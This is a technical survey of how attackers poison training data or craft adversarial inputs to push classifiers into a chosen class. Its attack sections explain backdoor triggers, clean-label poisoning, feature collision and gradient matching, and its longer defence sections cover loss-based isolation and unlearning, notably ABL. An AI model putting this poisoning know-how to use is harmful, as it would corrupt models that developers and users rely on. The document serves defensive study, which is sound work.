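# Training Methods That Stop Poisoned or Adversarial Inputs from Being Classified into an Attacker's Chosen Class

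## How attackers push inputs into a chosen class, and what a trainer can change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, as a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Most modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, so an attacker can corrupt those examples or alter the inputs that reach the trained classifier. Some attackers are satisfied with any wrong answer, while others want inputs assigned to a particular wrong class, called the target class, such as legitimate mail for a spam message. Training-time defences change the learning process to make these attacks harder.

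Data poisoning, or corrupting the training examples, is practical because developers rarely produce their own data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, note that dataset creators collect text and images from anonymous sources on the web. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, list real-world cases, including one in which a group of extremists tagged pictures of wheeled ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. Controlled experiments mostly use a few public image collections. The most common is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and frog. Others are MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (over a million photographs).

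### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns one probability for each class. In a neural network, the pixels pass through layers of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in those layers are called weights, written $\theta$. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called the image's features. A final step turns the features into probabilities that add up to one, and the prediction is the class with the highest probability.

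Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on an example with label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. At 0.01 it is about 4.6.

Stochastic gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. The training program draws a random batch $B$ of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights the other way:

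$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \nabla_\theta L(x, y).$$

The step size $\eta$ is called the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps with batches of 128, and training usually runs for many epochs.

A poisoned example, like any other, affects the network only through its gradient in that sum, which is computed from the label whether or not the label is true. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out that the update gives more weight to inputs on which the network does badly. An image that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence contributes almost nothing, while one that it gets wrong can have a large effect.

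### Backdoors

A backdoor is a learned rule that assigns any input containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to the target class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted one in a detector of American road signs. They added training pictures of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

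*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives one formula for the two commonest kinds of trigger. Rearranged slightly, the poisoned image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \big[(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p\big],$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, $\alpha$ is the pattern's opacity, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A small mask with $\alpha = 1$ gives a sticker. A mask over the whole image with a small $\alpha$ gives a faint overlay.

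The road-sign attack is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker also changes labels to the target class. This works because the trigger is the only feature of the mislabelled images that predicts their label. In principle it is also easy to notice, since anyone who looks will see a frog labelled as an airplane. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank by loss a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which is enough to expose the attack but not to remove it.

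Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. Simply stamping the trigger on real airplanes labelled as airplanes barely works, because the network can already recognise an airplane by its wings without using the trigger. When Turner and colleagues tried this, even 25% poisoning gave a success rate above 50% for only one class. They then altered each image slightly before adding the trigger, making it hard for a network to classify while a person could still see the right object. The loss on such an image stays high until the network learns to use the trigger.

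Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, skipped that step but needed more poisoned samples. On MNIST, their attack weakened quickly once they poisoned less than 20% of the target class. They contrast this with 1 to 4% for attacks that change labels, but some of the gap may arise because the 20% is a share of one class. With ten classes, that is only about 2% of the whole training set. This difference matters when comparing poisoning rates for clean-label attacks with those for other attacks.

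Tests of defences draw on a fairly stable set of backdoor attacks:

- In BadNets, the attacker stamps a small fixed patch on training images and relabels them.
- In the Trojan attack, the attacker searches a finished network for a pattern that it will learn easily, and plants that pattern by further training.
- In Blend, which comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, the attacker mixes a picture or an accessory such as glasses into the image.
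- In SIG, the traffic-sign version of the attack by Barni and colleagues, the attacker adds a faint wave of light and dark bands to correctly labelled images of the target class.
- In WaNet, the trigger is a slight, smooth bending of the whole image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, found that people asked to tell bent images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time, against less than 8% for four older kinds of trigger.
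- In the input-aware attack, a second network draws a different trigger for every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, also trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for some other image, and on CIFAR-10 it still gave the correct class to 88% of images with a mismatched trigger.

### One chosen input, and no trigger

A backdoor requires the attacker to reach the training data and, later, the input as well. Sometimes the input is out of reach. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can email people inside an organisation and so contribute to the filter's training data. Triggerless targeted poisoning is the attack for this situation: it makes the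 trained network misclassify one chosen, unaltered test input. (The vocabulary is a trap here. In *Poison Frogs!* the "target" is the test image, and the class where the attacker wants it to land is the "base class".)

Their method is feature collision. The attacker takes an image $b$ that really belongs to the target class, and looks for a poison image that resembles $b$ in its pixels but resembles the chosen test image $x^*$ in its features $\phi$:

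$$\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|^2.$$

A person labels the poison image correctly, as an instance of the target class. The network then has to move its decision boundary to fit that label, and $x^*$, which sits next to the poison in feature space, tends to end up on the target class's side too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer to tell dogs from fish. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials with a single poison image among about 1,800 training images. When they retrained every layer of a different network, the features shifted to separate the poison from $x^*$, and the attack needed about 50 poison images, each blended with a faint copy of $x^*$, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

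Gradient matching avoids that weakness. If an attacker could insert $x^*$ into the training set with the wrong label $t$, every training step on it would push the network towards the error. The attack in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) has a similar effect without inserting the image. It alters a few images of class $t$, within a small limit per pixel, so that the sum of their gradients points in nearly the same direction as $\nabla_\theta L(x^*, t)$. Ordinary training on the altered images, which still look normal, then also lowers the loss for classifying $x^*$ as $t$. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials against an 18-layer network trained from scratch, compared with 1.25% for feature collision in the same set-up. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images was enough for 80% success.

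The attacker in those trials knew which kind of network the victim would train. On a standard benchmark, poisons made with one type of network worked 45% of the time against the same type and 8% against a quite different one. Geiping and colleagues narrowed this gap by preparing the poisons on several types at once. Published success rates therefore depend heavily on what the attacker knows. By contrast, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who has seen neither the model nor the rest of the data.

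### Adversarial examples

The remaining route leaves the training data alone. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker alters slightly at test time so that the finished network misclassifies it. In the targeted form the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the network confident in the target class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

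The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With the norm written here, it caps the change to any single pixel value, commonly at 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The standard method, projected gradient descent, keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, takes a step that lowers the loss for $t$, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

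The untargeted form instead maximises $L(x + \delta, y)$ for the correct label $y$, and accepts any wrong class. Turner and colleagues use it in one version of their clean-label attack to make training images hard to learn. Most research on adversarial examples measures the untargeted form, but a defence's results can differ between the two forms. Untargeted successes include every targeted success, along with errors that don't achieve a targeted attacker's goal, such as classifying a stop sign as a warning sign when the attacker wanted a speed-limit sign.

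An adversarial example exploits patterns the network learned from clean data, so the trainer has no poisoned data to remove. The trainer's main defense is adversarial training, in which the training set includes adversarial versions of the examples with their correct labels.

### What the trainer controls, and may not know

All the defences at issue assume that the trainer is honest but the data may have been tampered with. This excludes part of the backdoor literature. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one, and the published versions of WaNet and the input-aware attack also give the attacker full control of training. Nguyen and Tran set training-time defences aside for that reason. Anyone testing such a defence against WaNet must first convert the attack into a poisoned dataset. The conversion changes how demanding the attack is,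 because WaNet alters two groups of training images. About 10% carry the trigger, which is a warp of the image, and roughly another 20% carry a randomly disturbed version of the warp and keep their correct labels.

An honest trainer can change every part of the update formula. The trainer can choose which examples enter the sum, how often, and in what order. They can replace a label $y$, or withhold it so that the network learns from the image alone. They can use a loss $L$ that rewards something besides fitting the labels. They can also change the update rule to cap the size of each example's gradient, add noise, or increase the loss on selected examples so that the network loses what it learned from them, which is called unlearning.

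The trainer often knows much less. Many defences need a small set of examples known to be clean, like the 1,024 images in the ranking experiment above, and a team that buys or scrapes its data may not have one. The trainer normally doesn't know the trigger or the target class either. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) starts from the hardest version of the problem, in which the trainer does not even know whether the data contains poison. A defence for that situation must have little downside on clean data, since the trainer will run it there too.

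A rule such as "set aside the most suspicious 10%" relies on a guess about the poisoning rate, and that guess can be far off. Chen and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 90% with only about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of 600,000 (less than 0.01%). Later work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

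Two other kinds of defence act after training. The first filters inputs at deployment. STRIP, for example, overlays other pictures on an incoming image and flags the image if the prediction does not change, since a trigger tends to survive the overlay. The second inspects or repairs a finished model. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Both kinds suit someone who receives a model from someone they don't know. Neither uses the trainer's main advantage, which is access to the poisoned data, and STRIP has to run as long as the model is in use. In the six-way scheme of Cinà and colleagues, the methods that use this data are training data sanitisation, which removes harmful examples before training, and robust training, which limits their influence during training. In practice the two overlap, because several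 defences use a first round of training to decide which examples to keep for a second.

### Measuring an attack, and why ordinary testing misses it

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify CIFAR-10 images as airplanes. The attacker takes 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, all from the other nine classes, stamps a trigger on them and relabels them as airplanes. This poisons 10% of the training set but half of the images labeled as airplanes, since the class has 5,000 real ones.

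The trainer tests the finished network on the 10,000 ordinary test images. The network classifies 9,400 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker then stamps the trigger on each of the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes. The network classifies all of them as airplanes, so the attack success rate is 100%. Real results are close to these numbers. Nguyen and Tran report a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55% for WaNet on CIFAR-10.

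The 1,000 test images of real airplanes are left out of the second test because they would distort it. A network with no backdoor, the same 94% accuracy, and errors spread evenly over the classes would label about 60 of the 9,000 other images as airplanes, a "success rate" of 0.7%. Including the real airplanes would raise that rate to 10% without any attack. Turner and colleagues exclude the target class in their definition, but the formula in a more recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not. A residual 10% can therefore mean a surviving backdoor in one paper and a clean network in another.

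A defended network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify triggered images. For example, it might label a frog with the trigger as "deer" instead of the attacker's chosen class, "airplane". Accuracy on triggered images, scored against their true labels, accounts for these errors. In triggerless poisoning, each attack targets a single test image, so Geiping and colleagues report the share of freshly trained networks that misclassify that image as the attacker intended.

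The usual measure for adversarial examples is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. The figure means little without the budget and the attack, because a weak attack leaves more inputs correctly classified than a strong one. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, usually gives a lower and more accurate estimate. Robust accuracy also counts every wrong class as a failure, so a defence could keep inputs out of the target class without raising this figure.

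Clean accuracy, the number most developers watch, barely reflects these attacks. In the airplane example, none of the 10,000 ordinary test images contains the trigger, so they never activate the backdoor. Learning the backdoor also need not reduce clean accuracy. The network learns to recognise objects from the 45,000 clean images and to respond to the trigger from the 5,000 poisoned ones, and it can fit both because the trigger distinguishes the two groups. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues compared backdoored networks with a clean one for all 90 pairs of source and target digit. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and in some cases it was lower. Triggerless poisoning is even harder to see, because one misclassified image in 10,000 changes clean accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

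Barni and colleagues note that, in the clean-label setting, the trigger should be sufficient but not necessary for the network to predict the target class. If too many of the target class's training images carry the trigger, the network may stop recognising that class without it, which lowers clean accuracy and can expose the attack. An attacker can avoid this by poisoning fewer images.

Attackers can sometimes influence the test set too. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers developers who choose training data because it raises their score on a public benchmark, and an attacker who publishes the training data, the benchmark's test set, or both. Such a developer might keep the poisoned data because the test score is good.

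## Isolating examples that are learned too fast, then unlearning them

A backdoor often shows up in the training loss, even though it doesn't show up in test accuracy. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In every case, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images was still declining steadily. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and at higher poisoning rates.

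The paper's other observation is that a backdoor ties the trigger to one class. The trainer only has to break that association to disable the backdoor, and a few poisoned images may be enough to do so. The resulting method, ABL, finds those images by their fast drop in loss and then reverses training on them.

### Why the network learns the trigger first

The trigger always predicts the same label and is the same, or nearly the same, in every poisoned image, whereas real frogs and airplanes vary far more. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large independent comparison of attacks and defences, found that the gradients of poisoned images are larger than those of clean images, especially in early epochs. They also agree with one another more, probably because they all push the network towards one class. When only 0.1% of the images are poisoned, however, their combined push is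 too weak to dominate the updates.

*DLP* (2024) reports the same pattern in accuracy. Early in training, the network fits the labels of poisoned images better than those of clean ones. But Wu and colleagues also found an exception. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although the attack eventually succeeded. They suspect the cause is data augmentation, which commonly involves randomly cropping and altering training images and can disturb a small patch. The ABL experiments used no augmentation while isolating suspected poisoned images, so a trainer who leaves it on may see a weaker signal.

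### Stage one: holding the loss near a threshold

According to *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, deleting the images with the lowest loss after five epochs fails to stop an attack. The loss on poisoned images drops quickly only on average, so some still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 images to work. Waiting longer doesn't help, because by about epoch 20 many clean images have a low loss too.

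ABL therefore keeps the two groups apart by changing the loss:

$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\,\text{sign}\big(L(x,y)-\gamma\big)\cdot L(x,y)\,\big].$$

Here $D$ is the whole training set, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and $\gamma$ is a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5. The sign function equals $+1$ when the loss is above the threshold, so training proceeds as usual, and $-1$ when it is below, so each step raises the loss (gradient ascent).

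Take an image with a loss of 0.2, meaning that the network gives its label a probability of about 0.82. Since $0.2 - 0.5$ is negative, the image contributes $-0.2$ to $L_1$. Considering this image alone, the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(-\nabla_\theta L) = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L.$$

For a small step, this raises the loss by about $\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a squared gradient length of 1, the loss goes from 0.2 to about 0.3, whereas ordinary training would have lowered it to about 0.1. After a few such steps the loss passes 0.5, the sign flips, and ordinary training resumes. The loss on clean images ends up hovering around the threshold, where the model gives their labels a probability of roughly 0.6.

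Poisoned images follow the same rule but don't hover there. The paper says this is because their loss falls too fast for the threshold to hold them. The cross-entropy loss probably helps too. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score for the labelled class has size $1 - p_y(x)$, which is about 0.18 at a loss of 0.2 but only 0.001 at a loss of 0.001, so gradient ascent has very little effect on an image once the network is almost certain about it.

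After 20 epochs, the trainer ranks all images by loss and isolates the 1% with the lowest values. Under a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the images isolated after ordinary training were poisoned, compared with the 10% a random draw would give. With a threshold of $\gamma = 0.5$, the share was 100%. It rose from 21% to 100% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, and from 89% to 100% on GTSRB. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 worked equally well in this test, though 1.5 made training less stable. The isolation step took about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a tenth of normal training time.

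### Stage two: unlearning from a small sample

The second stage lowers the loss on the images that the trainer kept, $\hat D_c$, and raises it on the isolated ones, $\hat D_b$:

$$L_2 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}\big[L(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}\big[L(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose the training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 of them poisoned, and the trainer isolates 500. Even if all 500 are poisoned, the remaining 49,500 images, which are treated as clean, still include 4,500 poisoned ones, or 9.1%. The network then learns the backdoor from 4,500 images while unlearning it from 500.

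Unlearning can still outweigh the effect of the leftover poisoned images because the formula averages the isolated and remaining images separately. Each isolated image has a weight of 1/500, and each remaining image 1/49,500. The 4,500 leftover poisoned images make up only 9.1% of the remaining images, while the 500 isolated images are all poisoned. If poisoned images have gradients of similar size, the push away from the backdoor is 11 times as strong as the push towards it. By the same arithmetic, the ratio falls to about 2 when half of the training set is poisoned, and to about 1.4 at 70%.

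In the experiments, the researchers trained the network normally on all the data for 60 epochs between the two stages, to recover the accuracy lost while the threshold kept the loss high. The network could learn the backdoor fully during this period. The unlearning then took 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate.

### What the original tests found

ABL cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69% on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with each attack poisoning 10% of the training data. Average clean accuracy was 84.76%, slightly above the 83.55% of the undefended networks. The best of three methods that repair a finished model left an average success rate of 20.40%, even though it had a clean sample equal to 5% of the training data and ABL had no clean sample.

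The 7.69% averages two quite different groups of attacks. Seven had success rates between 0% and 5.33%, averaging 1.8%. The other three were Blend at 16.23%, the input-aware attack at 18.46%, and a composite attack, which builds its trigger from ordinary image features, at 29.81%. Blend also had high success rates on GTSRB (24.59%) and the ImageNet subset (21.42%).

The paper suggests that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate and unlearn because they mix the trigger into the background, and clean images can contain similar patterns. This explanation fits Blend better than SIG, whose success rate ABL reduced to 0.09% on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, the researchers used 500 clean images to help reconstruct triggers from a finished model, and gradient ascent on those triggers cut Blend's success rate to 1.17%. Blend's higher rate in the main test may therefore be due more to the isolated images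 than to the unlearning.

The researchers also varied the poisoning rate while still isolating 1% of the data. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after ABL.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.01% | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.16% | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 8.58% | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
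| Input-aware | 13.36% | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

The decline at high rates is roughly what one would expect from the shrinking ratio between the two averages, though BadNets barely changes. At 50% poisoning, ABL also reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. According to the paper, nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned.

### Why deleting the isolated images can leave the backdoor

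Having found 500 poisoned images, most people would delete them or correct their labels. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* compares ten such alternatives against a BadNets attack with 10% poisoning and an initial success rate of 100%. The researchers first isolated 20% of the data, twice the number of poisoned images, and then repeated the test with 1%. These are the success rates that remained for five of the alternatives and for ABL:

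| Treatment after isolation | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise to the isolated images | 57.54% | 100% |
| Shuffle the isolated images' labels | 30.23% | 99.98% |
| Delete them, fine-tune all layers on the rest | 99.12% | 100% |
| Delete them, retrain from scratch on the rest | 11.21% | 100% |
| Relabel them with a network trained on the rest | 21.26% | 100% |
| ABL's gradient ascent | 3.04% | 3.04% |

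(The two figures for gradient ascent are identical to the main result, which used 1% isolation, so the first column may not be an even comparison.)

Fine-tuning, which continues training the existing network, fails even with 20% of the training examples isolated, because the network has already learned the backdoor and training on the remaining clean images does little to change its response to the trigger. Fine-tuning only the last layers worked better, with an attack success rate of 22.33%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.43% to 77.65%.

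Retraining from scratch avoids that problem and works fairly well when the trainer isolates 20% of the data. With 1% isolated, 4,500 poisoned images remain, far more than an attacker needs. Four of the six attacks tested at low poisoning rates had success rates near 100% with only 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of CIFAR-10. A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 poisoned images still leaves 250. Deletion therefore has to be nearly complete, whereas gradient ascent can work from a small sample if most of it is poisoned.

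Raising the isolation rate from 1% towards 20% reduced attack success further, but more clean images ended up in the unlearning set and clean accuracy fell. Rates below 5% worked reasonably well against the six attacks tested.

### When the isolated images are clean

Wu and colleagues found that isolation can fail completely when they ran ABL on CIFAR-10 against the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. All 500 isolated images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but at 5% all 500 were clean and the backdoor survived. The gap in loss between poisoned and clean images was smaller at 5%. If these rates are shares of the whole dataset, the 10% case is extreme, because a clean-label attacker would have to poison every training image in the target class.

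In that situation the trainer is raising the loss on 500 clean images and doing nothing about the trigger. On an entirely clean CIFAR-10, where every isolated image is clean, ABL reached 88.41% accuracy, against 89.12% for ordinary training. The small drop is good for a trainer whose data is clean, but it also means that accuracy may not reveal a failed defence when the data is poisoned.

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) points out that ranking examples by loss can pick out an easy class instead of the poison, because average loss differs between classes. An attacker could also try to give the poisoned examples a high loss. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* left open how an attacker could do this without controlling the training, and later attackers designed poison that networks learn slowly.

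### When unlearning goes too far

Gradient ascent can also do damage when the isolated images really are poisoned. The cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y(x)$ grows without limit as the probability of the labelled class approaches zero. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ approaches 1 as the network stops assigning these images to the target class, so ascent pushes hardest after the unlearning has succeeded. Under $L_2$, only the gradients from the other images and the trainer's choice of when to stop limit this process.

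Chen, Wu and Zhou compared ABL's unlearning with a modified version, using the same isolated images for both. With ABL, clean accuracy dropped sharply as the attack success rate fell. Their version stayed accurate because it raises the loss only on isolated images that the network still assigns to the given label:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}\big[L(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x)=y)\,L(x,y)\big].$$

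The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the network's prediction $f(x)$ matches the label and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the unlearning. Once the network stops classifying a poisoned frog as an "airplane", that image drops out of the sum. They also blame excessive unlearning for ABL's results in their wider tests, where the average attack success rate was 2.70% but clean accuracy was 89.41%, compared with 94.04% without a defence.

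Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) avoid gradient ascent in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, noting that it has fallen short at removing backdoors in small-scale settings. They take a backdoored version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and fine-tune it on a small set of triggered images to reinforce the backdoor. They then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the backdoored model's weights. With 2,000 triggered images, this removed at least 97.9% of the attack's success in every test on three image datasets and kept about 96% of clean accuracy on average. However, the method repairs a model after training rather than preventing the backdoor, and in those tests the defender knew the trigger.

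### A second output for the suspects

The original ABL procedure has separate phases with different losses, and its isolated set never changes, so an early mistake is permanent. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, replaced this with a single training run in which the sorting continues throughout. They attached a second output, or head, to the network's early layers, reasoning that a trigger is simple enough for a shallow network to learn, while recognising objects takes the full depth.

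The second head trains alone on all the data for two epochs. The trainer then scores each image by how quickly its loss has changed:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{L_i - L_{i-1}}{(i-1)^2},$$

where $L_i$ is the image's loss in epoch $i$. The denominator gives early changes the most weight. An image with losses of 2.3, 0.3 and 0.1 scores $-2.0 - 0.2/4 = -2.05$, while one with losses of 2.3, 1.9 and 1.6 scores about $-0.48$. The 20% of images with the largest drops form the suspect set, and the trainer recalculates the division after every epoch.

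The main head learns from the other 80%. The second head, which the trainer later discards, learns from the suspects with their given labels, so the method lowers the loss on suspected poison instead of raising it. The trainer also takes the 1% of images with the largest drops and treats the second head's most common prediction for them as the attacker's target class. It relabels each of these images with the non-target class to which the main head gives the highest probability, and the main head trains on them too.

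The new labels were right for 63% to 89% of the images in dirty-label and feature-based attacks. In clean-label attacks they were always wrong, because the target class was already the correct label. The wrong labels still helped, since any label other than the target class weakens the link between the trigger and that class. With neither relabelling nor a substitute, attack success rose by an average of 8.11 percentage points. When Jiang and colleagues used ABL's gradient ascent on the same 1% instead of relabelling, attack success rose by only 0.99 points, but clean accuracy fell by 3.53 points.

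Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 5.83%, compared with 8.58% for ABL in the same tests. The composite attack still succeeded 25.64% of the time. The method did not reduce accuracy on clean data, which was 89.39%, compared with 89.32% for ordinary training. On time series such as heart recordings, it cut the average success rate of three attacks from 91.00% to 3.07%. The second head adds about 20% to the number of weights and 25% to the running time.

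Relabelling still requires accurate sorting. Fewer than five poisoned images in the main head's training data were enough to raise attack success noticeably. For the composite attack, the suspect set contained 91.6% of the poisoned images after ten epochs, which would leave about 420 of 5,000 outside it.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use ABL's two tools in reverse. They found that some clean images have losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold separates the groups. They therefore train a throwaway network to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible, using the stage-one loss with $\gamma = 0.01$ and applying gradient ascent to the images that look clean. This network can identify the poisoned images much more reliably, and they then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

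### Learning from the classes that the label leaves out

All of these methods depend on finding at least some of the poisoned examples. In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) instead change the labels of every training image. They noticed that a backdoored network still has useful information about a poisoned image, even though it gives the attacker's class the highest probability. In a BadNets test, the correct class was among the top two more than 80% of the time.

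They first train a network in the usual way, backdoor included. For each training image they then remove the labelled class from its output and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the network sees a dog with a trigger, labelled as a truck, and returns 0.97 for truck, 0.02 for dog and 0.01 for everything else. Without truck, the probability of dog becomes 0.67. A second network trains on these rescaled probabilities. (Huo and Wolter call this "non-target" training, but their "target" is whatever label an image has, which is the attacker's class only for poisoned images.)

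This step alone is a weak defence. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the average success rate of six attacks by 16.12 percentage points, from 94.43% to about 78%. The label-consistent attack fell from 99.97% to 45.89%, but BadNets fell only from 97.89% to 91.17%.

The rest of the method requires a small trusted set of clean data, on which the two networks train together. The second network imitates the first one's output probabilities, the first imitates the second one's internal features, and both fit the correct labels. With a trusted set equal to 5% of the training data, the average attack success rate fell to 3.30%, while clean accuracy dropped from 91.12% to 88.02%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data already reduced attack success to 13.19%, so the clean images account for much of the improvement. The extra steps helped most against the label-consistent attack, where the success rate was 54.37%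 after fine-tuning and 1.92% after the full method.

NT-ML repairs a model that has already learned the backdoor, and it needs trusted data, which ABL was designed to work without. However, NT-ML doesn't depend on how quickly the network learned the trigger or on whether the trainer can tell which images carry it.

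## Dividing the training set into clean and suspect examples

ABL isolates a small sample of the poisoned examples and leaves the rest in the training set. Other defences try to sort the whole set into clean and suspect examples. The trainer gives every example a score that should differ between clean and poisoned data, splits the set by score, and trains the final network on the part that looks clean.

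Some of these methods discard the suspect examples. Others keep the suspect images without their labels and train on them together with the clean, labelled examples, which is called semi-supervised learning. A frog image that contains the attacker's trigger and is labelled as an airplane harms training through its label, but the image itself can still help the network learn what frogs look like. MixMatch, a common form of semi-supervised learning, uses the network's own predictions in place of the missing labels.

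The methods also differ in the data and models they require. DBD, D-ST, PIPD and HARVEY need only the poisoned data. ASD and prototype-guided learning need ten trusted images per class, and CLIP-guided separation needs a large external pretrained model.

### Two kinds of sorting error

A split can leave poisoned images in the clean part, and the ABL tests showed that even a few hundred may be enough to preserve the backdoor. Recall is the share of all poisoned images that the split puts in the suspect part, so higher recall means fewer are left in the clean part.

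A split can also put clean images in the suspect part. This lowers the final network's accuracy on clean images, because it learns from fewer labelled examples. The clean images most at risk are unusual ones, which are hard for a network to classify, and ordinary members of the target class, which share their label with the poisoned images. If the target class is airplanes and the trainer discards most of the real ones, the network will be bad at recognising airplanes. Precision is the share of the suspect part that is poisoned, so low precision means that much of the suspect part is clean. Setting aside a fixed share of the data limits precision. For example, if 10% of the data is poisoned and the trainer always sets aside half, precision cannot exceed 20%.

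### Learning features without the labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, compared the features of poisoned images after ordinary training and after training without labels. Ordinary training grouped the images containing the trigger into a separate cluster regardless of what they showed, while training without labels placed them among images of their real class.

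The DBD method trains all layers except the last few on the images alone, before it uses any labels. In this first stage, the training program makes two randomly altered versions of each image, and the network learns to give those two similar features and to give other images different ones. Nothing in this stage ties the trigger to a class, and the random alterations also damage the trigger.

The trainer then freezes these layers and trains the remaining ones on all the images with their given labels. A triggered frog image now has frog-like features that contradict its "airplane" label, so its loss should stay high. The trainer keeps the labels of the half of the training set with the lowest losses, removes the labels from the other half, and fine-tunes the whole network by semi-supervised learning. In ABL, by contrast, a low loss marks an image as suspect.

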